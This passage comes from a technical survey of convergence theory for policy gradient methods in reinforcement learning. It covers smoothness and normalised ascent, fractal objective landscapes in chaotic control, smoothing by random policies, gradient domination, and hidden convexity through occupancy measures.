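The smoothness constant of 5/2 guarantees a gain of only $\|\nabla V\|^2/5$ per step. When the gradient has length 0.001, this is $2\times10^{-7}$, compared with $8\times10^{-5}$ for normalised ascent. The guaranteed gain for normalised ascent is proportional to the gradient's length instead of its square, which is why normalised ascent converges exponentially fast and ordinary softmax ascent with a constant step does not.

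With many states the local smoothness constant is still proportional to the gradient, but the factor in front is large: $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ times $3+4(C_\infty-(1-\gamma))/(1-\gamma)$. Here $C_\infty$ is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of the share of time a policy spends in a state to the weight $\mu$ gives that state. With 100 states, uniform $\mu$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a process in which some policy can stay almost permanently in one state, $C_\infty$ is close to 100, and the step length for normalised ascent in the theorem is $1.25\times10^{-6}$. Ordinary ascent with its permitted step size moves $1.25\times10^{-7}$ times the length of the gradient. Normalisation therefore moves the logits further only when the gradient is shorter than 10, and the ratio of the two step lengths grows without limit as the gradient shrinks.

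Computing $C_\infty$ requires knowing how every policy behaves. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) avoids this computation with an Armijo line search, which starts with a long step and shortens it until the value rises by at least a set fraction of what the gradient predicts. The paper reports that, with exact gradients, the line search performs about as well as normalised ascent.

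*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the idea of a local constant beyond tabular policies, to one-state problems in which the logits are linear functions of shared features. Most of these gains depend on exact gradients, however. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) recommends normalised over ordinary ascent when gradients are exact, but that recommendation does not cover dividing by the length of a noisy gradient estimate.

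### Chaotic dynamics and fractal landscapes

Everything so far concerns finitely many states. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies control problems with continuous states, deterministic transitions and deterministic policies. In these problems, two trajectories that start arbitrarily close together can still drift apart.

The maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how fast they drift apart. A small gap $\delta$ between two states grows to about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps. Discounting shrinks the importance of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the effect of the gap on the value is roughly $\delta\sum_t(\gamma e^{\lambda})^t$. The sum is finite if $\lambda<-\log\gamma$, and the value then changes by at most a constant times $\delta$, a property called Lipschitz continuity. The trouble starts when

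$$\lambda>-\log\gamma ,$$

that is, when trajectories separate faster than discounting makes the future unimportant. The threshold is 0.105 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.010 at $\gamma=0.99$, so with the larger discount factor it is enough for gaps to grow by slightly more than 1% per step.

Above the threshold the sum diverges, but the value stays finite because the states and rewards are bounded. The gap reaches the size of the whole state space after about $T=\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. From then on the rewards may differ completely, and their total discounted weight is $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting $T$ gives a difference in value of order

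$$\gamma^{T}=\delta^{\,-\log\gamma/\lambda}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the value is Hölder continuous with exponent $-\log\gamma/\lambda$ in both the starting state and the policy's parameters, so it changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to that power. An exponent of 1 is Lipschitz continuity, while a smaller one allows infinitely steep slopes, like that of $\sqrt{|x|}$ at zero. If the gap between nearby trajectories doubles at every step ($\lambda=\log 2$), the exponent is 1 at $\gamma=0.5$, 0.15 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.0145 at $\gamma=0.99$.

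The theorem guarantees at least this much regularity, but it does not prove that the value is non-smooth. For example, if every action in every state earned the same reward, the value would be constant however chaotic the dynamics were. The evidence of non-smoothness comes from examples and experiments.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how bad it can be. The state starts at 0, and the reward is $1-|s|$. The next state is the action, clipped to $[-1,1]$. The policy chooses the action $2s+b$, where $b$ is its only parameter. At $b=0$ the state never moves, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the value is 100. At $b=10^{-6}$ the state roughly doubles at every step, reaches 1 at step 20 and stays there, and the value is 17. As a function of $b$, the value has a spike at the optimum and no derivative there. An unstable fixed point is enough to cause this, even without chaos.

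In a chaotic system, the objective can be rough over a whole range of parameters. Wang and colleagues computed the value for the logistic map, $s_{t+1}=\theta s_t(1-s_t)$, treating $\theta$ as the policy parameter and varying it from 3.3 to 3.9. The curve became more jagged as $\gamma$ rose, and at the highest $\gamma$ they tested it fluctuated sharply even within a tiny interval of $\theta$.

They also tested three simulated control tasks with neural network policies. They added Gaussian noise of width $w$ to the parameters of a randomly chosen initial policy and measured the variance of the resulting values. If the Hölder exponent is $\alpha$, this variance scales as $w^{2\alpha}$, so its log-log plot has slope $2\alpha$, and a slope well below 2 indicates roughness. The inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, gave a slope of 1.98. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic behaviour,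 gave an exponent of about 0.43 at $\gamma=0.9$. The hopper, a one-legged robot, gave a slope far below 2. The hopper policy's value along the estimated gradient direction was nearly a straight line at $\gamma=0.8$ and jagged at $\gamma=0.99$.

Three ingredients combine to produce the problem: continuous states, exponential divergence and an infinite horizon. With a finite horizon and differentiable dynamics, the return is a finite chain of differentiable functions and is itself differentiable. The escape is often only formal. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, bound the slope of a $T$-step return, as a function of the starting state, by

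$$K_R\,\frac{(\gamma K_f)^T-1}{\gamma K_f-1},$$

where $K_R$ is the largest slope of the reward and $K_f$ is the most that one step of the dynamics can stretch a gap. With $K_f=1.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 12 times $K_R$ for ten steps and more than $10^{18}$ times $K_R$ for a thousand.

The 2023 experiments used only the first 1,000 terms of the infinite sum. For the logistic map these terms are polynomials in $\theta$, so the curve is differentiable everywhere even though it looks jagged. Its derivative at a point is still useless for choosing a step of practical length. The experiments show that the curve is rough at the scale of an algorithm's steps, but they cannot show that the infinite-horizon value has no derivative.

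### Blurring the landscape with a random policy

In practice, policy gradient methods do train controllers for chaotic systems. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain this by the randomness of the policies. A typical policy for continuous actions chooses a mean $m$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The quantity it improves in a state $s$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the noise,

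$$L_s(m,\sigma^2)=\int Q^\pi(s,a)\,\mathcal N(a;\,m,\sigma^2)\,da .$$

Averaging $Q^\pi$ over Gaussian noise smooths it (an operation called mollification), so the average has a gradient even if $Q^\pi$ has none. As a function of $m$ and $\sigma^2$, the average satisfies the heat equation, with $m$ as position and $\sigma^2$ as time, and the jagged details of $Q^\pi$ fade as $\sigma^2$ grows. A ripple of frequency $k$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. At $\sigma=0.1$, a ripple with $k=1$ keeps 99.5% of its height, while one with $k=100$ shrinks to about $10^{-22}$ of its height.

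The heat equation describes one state at a time, but the smoothing extends to the whole objective. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the discounted objective is smooth whenever the rewards and the first and second derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta$ are uniformly bounded. The condition on the derivatives depends only on the policy, so chaotic dynamics do not affect it.

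A Gaussian policy does not quite satisfy it, because very unlikely actions give arbitrarily large first derivatives, but a similar argument works on average. In the problem with the parameter $b$, the first derivative of the log-probability of each action has mean square $1/\sigma^2$ and the second derivative is $-1/\sigma^2$. Adding these up over the choices that precede each reward bounds the second derivative of the value in $b$ by

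$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2},$$

whatever the dynamics. A deterministic policy corresponds to $\sigma=0$, where the bound is infinite.

The first drawback of adding noise is bias, because the noisy objective differs from the original. In the same problem, noise with $\sigma=0.05$ pushes the state off 0 at once, and the value at $b=0$ falls from 100 to about 5. The spike disappears, so nothing in the noisy objective marks $b=0$ as special.

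Blurring the objective can still help by leading to a different policy. Suppose the policy can also change the multiplier from 2. Every multiplier is equally good at $b=0$ without noise, but with noise the best multiplier is 0, which stops errors from growing and gives a value of about 96. Optimising the noisy objective therefore leads to a stable policy that is also optimal without noise.

The hopper experiments are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues trained the hopper to stand with $\sigma$ set to 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, using five random seeds for each value. Training was stable at 0.05 and 0.5. It was erratic at 0.005, where the smoothing was too weak to even out the jagged landscape, and it failed at 5. The landscape around the initial policy was fractal, but after 100 rounds of training at 0.05 the policy had moved into a smooth region where the hopper was stable.

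The opposite happened with a planar quadrotor, a drone simulated in two dimensions. Balancing it requires both propellers to push equally hard, and a slight difference tips it over, so the optimum is a narrow spike in the objective even though the system is not chaotic. When training started at the optimal policy, performance collapsed after one round and never recovered.

Gradually reducing the noise does not reliably remove the bias. It amounts to running the heat equation backwards, an ill-posed problem in which tiny errors can make the solution very wrong or a solution may not exist. At $\sigma=0.1$, undoing the blur multiplies an error at frequency $k=100$ by about $5\times10^{21}$. As $\sigma$ falls, the landscape becomes jagged again, and small differences between policies can lead training to quite different results.

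The second drawback is variance in the estimated gradient. Wang and colleagues argue that it rises with $\sigma$ because the sampled actions lead to a wider range of outcomes. Very small $\sigma$ can be just as harmful. If $Q^\pi$ has Hölder exponent $\alpha$ in the action, its variation across the noise is of order $\sigma^\alpha$, and the policy gradient formula multiplies this by a term of order $1/\sigma$. A single estimate is then of order $\sigma^{\alpha-1}$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks if $\alpha<1$. With $\alpha=0.43$, cutting $\sigma$ by a factor of 100 makes a typical estimate about 14 times larger. Wang and colleagues conclude that chaotic problems have a best intermediate noise level, but their argument is informal and they give no formula for that level.

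Blurring also does not guarantee a good final policy. In a single state, a random Gaussian policy is provably never a strict local maximum, because some nearby mean with a smaller variance does at least as well. But when many states share parameters, the improving directions can cancel.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Rudd-Jones and colleagues propose distributional reinforcement learning as a different source of smoothness for chaotic systems. It estimates the whole probability distribution of the return from each state and action, while ordinary methods estimate only the mean. The difference between two distributions is measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that if the distribution of next states moves by at most $K_P$ times the change in the current state, and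 $\gamma K_P<1$, then the return distributions from two states differ by at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$ times the distance between the states.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the mean return is equally smooth under the same conditions, so the theorem gives distributions no advantage over means. The condition is also strict, because in a deterministic system $K_P$ equals $K_f$ and the condition fails exactly where the fractal results apply. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that noise in real problems usually makes $K_P$ much smaller. Additive noise does not, however, because it only shifts the distribution of the next state without changing its shape, and the Wasserstein distance between two shifted copies of a distribution is the size of the shift. For any kind of noise, $K_P$ is at least as large as the sensitivity of the average next state.

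Their experiments give more support to the practical claim that learning distributions of returns makes training steadier. They compared DQN, which learns mean returns, with QRDQN, which learns the distributions, on four small chaotic problems with six random seeds each. On the logistic map, DQN's gradients sometimes shrank to about $10^{-7}$, while QRDQN's stayed within a steady range. QRDQN had little or no consistent advantage in final performance on the two problems where a good policy suppresses the chaos, but a clearer one on the two where a swimmer must navigate a chaotic flow.

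PPO, the policy gradient method in the comparison, converged in about a fifth of the time and achieved the highest return on every problem except the logistic map. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute this to the blurring effect of its random policy. That is plausible, but they did not vary the amount of noise, and PPO differs from the other two algorithms in many other ways. They suggest combining a policy gradient method with learned return distributions but have not yet tried it.

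## Proving that stationary policies are optimal

Smoothness only guarantees that gradient ascent approaches a stationary point, so a proof that it finds the best policy must also rule out suboptimal stationary points. Under the direct parametrisation, there are two main ways to do this. Gradient domination bounds the gap between a policy's value and the best value in terms of the size of the gradient. Hidden convexity replaces action probabilities with visit frequencies, which makes the problem concave. Both need a starting distribution $\mu$ that covers the states an optimal policy visits.

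### Gradient domination

A useful measure of how far a policy is from being stationary is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy:

$$G(\pi)=\max_{\bar\pi}\;(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_\pi V^{\pi}(\mu).$$

$G$ is never negative, because choosing $\bar\pi=\pi$ gives zero, and it equals zero exactly at the stationary policies. Lemma 4.1 of Agarwal and colleagues, from 2019, uses it to bound the gap from any starting distribution $\rho$:

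$$V^\star(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{d^{\pi}_\mu(s)}\;G(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,G(\pi),\qquad D=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Here $D$ is the distribution mismatch coefficient. If it is finite, every stationary policy is optimal.

The proof starts from the exact formula for the gap that the performance difference lemma gave earlier:

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)\sum_a\pi^\star(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

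In each state, the average advantage under $\pi^\star$ is at most the largest advantage, $\max_aA^\pi(s,a)$. This maximum is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under $\pi$ itself. Multiplying and dividing each term by $d^\pi_\mu(s)$, and then replacing the ratio of visits by its largest value, can therefore only increase the sum:

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\le\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{d^{\pi}_\mu(s)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_aA^\pi(s,a).$$

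The factor on the right is $G(\pi)$. To see this, let $\bar\pi$ choose an action with the largest advantage in every state, so that $\max_aA^\pi(s,a)=\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)$. Subtracting $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)$ changes nothing, because that sum is zero. Replacing $A^\pi$ by $Q^\pi$ changes nothing either, because the two differ by $V^\pi(s)$, which is the same for every action, and the differences $\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)$ sum to zero. This leaves

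$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi_\mu(s)\,\big(\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a)=(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu),$$

by the formula for the gradient under the direct parametrisation. No other choice of $\bar\pi$ makes it larger, so it equals $G(\pi)$. The second inequality in the lemma follows from $d^\pi_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$.

A concave function satisfies the same inequality with a constant of 1, since its graph lies on or below its tangent planes. Gradient domination therefore gives the only consequence of concavity needed here, but with a larger constant. With 1,000 states, a uniform $\mu$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the constant can be as large as 100,000.

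The inequality can hold with equality, as in the earlier process that rewards only two right choices in a row, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a tenth of episodes starting in the second state. The policy that always chooses wrongly has $G=0.1$, and its gap from the first state is 0.9. The optimal policy spends 9% of its discounted time in the second state, so $D=0.09/0.1=0.9$, leaving out the end of the episode, where there is nothing to choose. The bound is therefore $0.9/0.1\times0.1=0.9$, equal to the gap.

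Agarwal and colleagues trace the basic argument to Kakade and Langford's 2002 analysis of conservative policy iteration, which repeatedly mixes a little of an improved policy into the current one. Agarwal and colleagues' contribution was to state the argument as a gradient domination property, a notion that goes back to Boris Polyak in 1963, so that standard results on non-concave optimisation apply directly.

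### What the lemma gives for projected gradient ascent

For projected gradient ascent with the safe step size $\eta=(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma|\mathcal A|)$, Agarwal and colleagues proved that at least one of the first $T$ policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value whenever

$$T>\frac{64\,\gamma\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound comes from combining the lemma with the standard stationary-point guarantee. If $\beta$ is the smoothness constant, at least one of the first $T$ policies offers a first-order gain of at most $2\sqrt{2\beta/((1-\gamma)T)}$ per unit of distance moved. Two policies are at most $\sqrt{2|\mathcal S|}$ apart, and rounding this up to $2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ gives

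$$G\le4\sqrt{\frac{2\beta|\mathcal S|}{(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

Multiplying by $D/(1-\gamma)$, setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives the theorem. Of the six powers of the effective horizon, three come from $\beta=2\gamma|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^3$, one from the largest possible starting gap and two from squaring the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the lemma.

With ten states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, a uniform $\mu$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $D$ is at most 10 and the theorem requires about $1.2\times10^{13}$ updates. Value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, needs at most 72 sweeps for the same accuracy.

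The theorem's bound can also be very loose for projected gradient ascent itself. In the earlier problem of staying in a rewarding state or leaving it, with $\gamma=0.99$, the algorithm reaches the optimum in 2.7 million updates at the prescribed step size. The theorem's bound for coming within 1% of the best value is $1.3\times10^{14}$ updates.

Agarwal and colleagues state the result for the best policy found along the way, which means evaluating the policies to find out which one it is. With exact gradients this is unnecessary, because the last policy is the best. In each state, the algorithm adds a multiple $c>0$ of the Q values to the action probabilities and projects. A projection onto a convex set satisfies

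$$c\sum_a\big(\pi^{+}(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q^\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_a\big(\pi^{+}(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi^+$ is the new policy. The new policy's average advantage over the old one is therefore non-negative in every state, and by the performance difference lemma the value never falls from any starting state.

Later proofs used hidden convexity to improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$, as the derivation below shows. In 2024, Liu, Li and Wei proved that the gap shrinks exponentially for any constant step size when gradients are exact.

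### A chain on which the gradient almost vanishes

The iteration bound contains the square of the mismatch coefficient. To examine whether a better proof could remove this factor, Agarwal and colleagues constructed an example with $H+2$ states in a row. Every episode starts at the left-hand end, $s_0$. One of the four actions moves right and the others lead back. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it chooses the rightward action at the far end, and no other reward. The discount factor is $\gamma=H/(H+1)$, which makes the effective horizon $H+1$, and the best value is about $0.37(H+1)$.

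Their Proposition 4.1 covers every policy that gives each action a positive probability and gives the rightward action less than 1/4 in every state. For such policies,

$$\big\|\nabla^kV^\pi(s_0)\big\|\le\Big(\tfrac13\Big)^{H/4}\quad\text{for all }k\le\frac{H}{40\log(2H)}-1,$$

where $\nabla^k$ collects the derivatives of order $k$. The gap to the best value is nevertheless at least $(H+1)/8-(H+1)^2/3^H$.

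The condition on $k$ means that the proposition applies only to long chains. With natural logarithms, it covers first derivatives when $H$ is at least 562 and second derivatives when $H$ is at least 900. At $H=562$ the gradient is at most about $10^{-67}$, while the policy's value is at least 70 below the optimal value of about 207. At $H=10{,}000$ the proposition covers derivatives up to order 24.

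These thresholds come from the proof technique, and the problem appears well before they are reached. With $H=20$ and a uniformly random policy, a direct calculation gives a value below $10^{-8}$ from $s_0$, against a best value of 7.5, and $G$ is below $10^{-6}$. The agent moves left three times as often as right, so it almost never reaches the reward.

This is consistent with the lemma. Every episode starts in $s_0$, so $\mu$ gives no weight to the other states and $D$ is infinite. The first form of the lemma uses the policy's actual visits, and its largest ratio grows at least as fast as $4^H$. That ratio is still finite, because a policy that gives every action positive probability eventually reaches every state. These policies are therefore not stationary, and exact gradient ascent moves away from them, but extremely slowly.

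Starting episodes from many different states fixes the problem. If episodes on the chain with $H=20$ start equally often in all 22 states, $D$ is 7.9 for an agent evaluated from $s_0$. The lemma then implies that $G$ is at least 0.045 at the uniform policy, compared with less than $10^{-6}$ before.

Algorithms that escape saddle points do not help. They perturb the parameters or use second derivatives to find a direction in which the objective curves upwards, but they guarantee only that they end where the gradient is small and the objective does not curve strongly upwards in any direction. For $H \geq 900$, the policies in the proposition already meet this standard for any tolerance above $10^{-107}$, so an algorithm that starts at one of them can stop there. The objective is almost flat to many orders around these policies, and its local shape does not usefully indicate which direction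 to move in.

Rounding makes this worse, because in standard double-precision arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $10^{-17}$ to a probability near 1/4 leaves it unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues therefore expect numerical trouble on the chain even when the gradients are computed exactly.

The result applies only to methods that look for a policy with a small gradient. Exploration algorithms such as $E^3$ and R-MAX seek out states and actions they have rarely tried, and they solve the chain with a number of samples polynomial in its length.

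### A change of variables that makes the problem concave

Value, as noted earlier, is linear in the occupancy measure $\omega^\pi(s,a)=d^\pi_\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$:

$$V^\pi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\omega^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

An array of numbers $\omega(s,a)\ge0$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a\omega(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\omega(s,a).$$

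The time spent in a state must equal the time from starting there plus the discounted time from arriving there. These constraints are linear and the shares of time sum to one, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program with $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ variables. A linear function on a polytope has a maximum at a corner, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. This is another way to see that some deterministic policy is optimal.

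Milosevic and Scherf describe the resulting two-step method: find the best occupancy measure, then condition on the state to recover the policy,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\omega(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\omega(s,a')}.$$

The denominator is positive in every state if $\mu$ gives every state some weight. Since this formula inverts the map from policies to occupancy measures, the original problem becomes concave after an invertible change of variables. Researchers call this hidden convexity.

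In the earlier process that needs two right choices, averaging the action probabilities of the best and worst policies gave a value of only $\gamma/4$. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that chooses correctly half the time in the first state and always in the second, because only the best policy ever reaches the second state. Its value is $\gamma/2$, the average of the two policies' values.

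### From a straight line back to a gradient step

Policy gradient methods do not solve the linear program, and they do not know the optimal occupancy measure $\omega^\star$. A proof can still use $\omega^\star$ to show that a good nearby policy exists. Let $\omega_\kappa=(1-\kappa)\,\omega^\pi+\kappa\,\omega^\star$ be the point a fraction $\kappa$ of the way from the current occupancy measure to the optimal one. It belongs to a policy $\pi_\kappa$ with value

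$$V^{\pi_\kappa}(\mu)=(1-\kappa)\,V^\pi(\mu)+\kappa\,V^\star(\mu),$$

so moving to $\pi_\kappa$ would shrink the gap by a factor of $1-\kappa$. Applying the inverse map shows that $\pi_\kappa$ mixes the current and optimal policies separately in each state:

$$\pi_\kappa(\cdot\mid s)=(1-w_s)\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)+w_s\,\pi^\star(\cdot\mid s),\qquad w_s=\frac{\kappa\,d^{\pi^\star}_\mu(s)}{(1-\kappa)\,d^{\pi}_\mu(s)+\kappa\,d^{\pi^\star}_\mu(s)}.$$

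The weight is larger in states that the optimal policy visits more often than the current policy does. It never exceeds $\kappa M$, where $M=D/(1-\gamma)$ and $D$ is the mismatch coefficient with $\rho=\mu$. The squared distance from $\pi$ to $\pi_\kappa$ is therefore at most $2|\mathcal S|M^2\kappa^2$.

A projected gradient step of size $1/\beta$ does almost as well as moving to $\pi_\kappa$. Among all policies $\pi'$, it chooses the one that maximises

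$$V^\pi(\mu)+\nabla V^\pi(\mu)^\top(\pi'-\pi)-\tfrac\beta2\|\pi'-\pi\|^2,$$

which by smoothness is a lower bound on $V^{\pi'}(\mu)$ and falls short of it by at most $\beta\|\pi'-\pi\|^2$. The new policy's value is thus at least that of $\pi_\kappa$ minus $\beta\|\pi_\kappa-\pi\|^2$. If $\delta_t$ is the gap after $t$ updates,

$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1-\kappa)\,\delta_t+2\beta|\mathcal S|M^2\kappa^2 .$$

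This is a contraction with an error term. The inequality holds for every $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm never needs to choose one. The best choice is $\kappa=\delta_t/(4\beta|\mathcal S|M^2)$, which is below 1 whenever $\gamma\ge0.1$, and it gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{\delta_t^2}{8\beta|\mathcal S|M^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta_T\le\frac{8\beta|\mathcal S|M^2}{T}.$$

Substituting $\beta$ and $M$ shows that

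$$T\ge\frac{16\,\gamma\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon}$$

updates are enough. In the case with ten states this is about $3\times10^{10}$, which is 400 times fewer than before. The bound is for the gap under $\mu$. For another starting distribution $\rho$ the gap is at most $\max_s\rho(s)/\mu(s)$ times larger, since no state has a negative gap.

The two proofs agree to first order. Along the line from $\omega^\pi$ to $\omega^\star$, the value rises at a constant rate equal to the whole gap. At the start of the line, the chain rule gives the same rate as a sum over states of $d^{\pi^\star}_\mu(s)/d^\pi_\mu(s)$ times the first-order gain from moving towards $\pi^\star$ in that state. This is the performance difference lemma, and replacing the ratios by the largest one gives gradient domination. The hidden convexity proof gets a better rate because it also uses how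 the value changes further along the line.

### Exploration, imitation and other concave utilities

The contraction uses the linearity of value only to show that the value at $\omega_\kappa$ is at least $(1-\kappa)$ times the current value plus $\kappa$ times the optimal value. This inequality also holds for any concave function of the occupancy measure. The argument therefore extends to concave objectives $F(\omega)$ that are not sums of rewards, a setting called reinforcement learning with general utilities.

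One example is exploration without rewards, where the agent tries to spread its visits evenly over states by maximising their entropy $-\sum_sd(s)\log d(s)$. Another is imitation, where the agent minimises the distance between its own occupancy measure and an expert's. The best policy may then have to be random. In a process that forks into two dead ends, an agent must choose each with probability 1/2 to visit both equally often. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make the general point that the optimal policy may be random, which rules out the standard methods that learn values and then act greedily on them.

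By the chain rule, the gradient of $F(\omega^\pi)$ is the ordinary policy gradient for a process whose reward is $\partial F/\partial\omega(s,a)$, evaluated at the current policy. This "pseudo-reward" changes as the policy changes. For entropy it equals $-\log d(s)$ up to a constant, and $-\log d(s)$ is 4.6 for a state where the agent spends 1% of its time and 0.7 for one where it spends half.

Gradient domination survives as well. Concavity gives

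$$F(\omega^\star)-F(\omega^\pi)\le\nabla F(\omega^\pi)^\top(\omega^\star-\omega^\pi),$$

and the right-hand side is the difference in value between $\pi^\star$ and $\pi$ when the pseudo-reward is frozen at its current value, up to a factor of $1-\gamma$. The proof of Lemma 4.1 then goes through with the same constant, where $\pi^\star$ is now the policy that maximises $F$. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove global optimality for concave utilities in the tabular case using gradient domination. They present it as a way to bring in proof techniques from ordinary policy gradient theory and to go beyond the direct parametrisation.

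Convergence rates also require $F$ to be smooth, and entropy has an infinite slope where the occupancy is zero. For entropy over states, a starting distribution $\mu$ that covers every state prevents this, because $d(s)$ never falls below $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. With 100 states, a uniform $\mu$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the second derivatives can still reach 10,000 in magnitude. State-action occupancies have no such lower bound, because a policy can give an action probability zero. Lin and colleagues add a small constant $c$ to every occupancy before taking the entropy, and the smoothness constant is then $1/c$.

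### The price of working with other parameters

The direct parametrisation has an explicit inverse map. For other parametrisations, proofs by hidden convexity usually assume that a suitable inverse exists. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, states the assumption for softmax policies. Near every parameter vector $\theta$, the map from parameters to occupancy measures must be one-to-one. Its local inverse must be Lipschitz, with the same constant for every $\theta$. A short step from the current occupancy measure towards the optimal one must also stay inside the region where the inverse exists, with a minimum step length that works for every $\theta$.

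Under this assumption, their theorem for sampled gradients bounds the expected gap after $T$ updates by

$$(1-\kappa)^T\delta_0+C_3\,\frac{\kappa}{\eta}+C_4\,\frac{\eta}{\kappa}\Big(\frac1N+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of sampled trajectories per update and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the error in estimating the occupancy measure. The first term is the contraction, the second comes from curvature and the third from noise. Balancing them takes on the order of $m\,\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, where $m$ is the number of parameters in the model that estimates state visits. The count does not grow with the number of states, although the error bound assumes that the model can represent the true visits.

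In *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023) had already achieved global optimality with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce noise.

According to the 2024 paper, the assumption holds for tabular policies but needs restrictions for softmax logits. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the map from logits to policies is not one-to-one. There is also no single Lipschitz constant for mapping policies back to logits. With two actions, the logit difference changes at a rate of $1/(p(1-p))$ as the probability $p$ of one action changes, and this rate grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic.

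*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) deals with both problems by fixing one logit in each state at zero and keeping the others between $-R$ and $R$. It proves that an $R$ of order $\log(|\mathcal A|/\varepsilon)$ is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of any policy in every state. The inverse map from policies to logits is then Lipschitz, but its constant depends on the accuracy. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the constant is about 200, and it roughly doubles each time $\varepsilon$ halves, so a bound that treats it as fixed leaves out this growth.

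Wolf and colleagues use hidden convexity to maximise the entropy of the occupancy measure subject to a convex constraint, such as a safety budget or a limit on how far the agent may deviate from an expert. They subtract a multiple of the squared constraint violation from the entropy. This penalised objective is still concave in the occupancy measure, and they prove that the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best constrained entropy and violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. Earlier policy gradient guarantees for such problems applied to averages over all the policies produced in training. If those policies alternately break the constraint by 1 and satisfy it with 1 to spare, the average violation is zero although half of them are unsafe.

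Lin and colleagues, by contrast, guarantee the performance of a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. Concavity makes the mixture at least as good as the average policy. In return, they do not need a spread-out start. Their algorithm addresses the difficulty that the chain illustrates by adding a bonus to the estimated value of poorly explored actions. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples if it gathers fresh data for every update and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if it reuses old data, up to an error that depends on the policy class. The guarantee assumes a fixed number of steps per episode and transition probabilities that are linear in known features.

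### One policy for several environments

When the objective is uncertain, an agent can maximise the worst case over several utilities that are concave in the occupancy measure. This problem still has hidden convexity, because the minimum of concave functions is concave. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study it in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. They obtain a global guarantee when the process is tabular, its transition probabilities are known and the algorithm optimises the occupancy measure directly. For general policy parameters, they prove only convergence to a stationary point, at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ updates.

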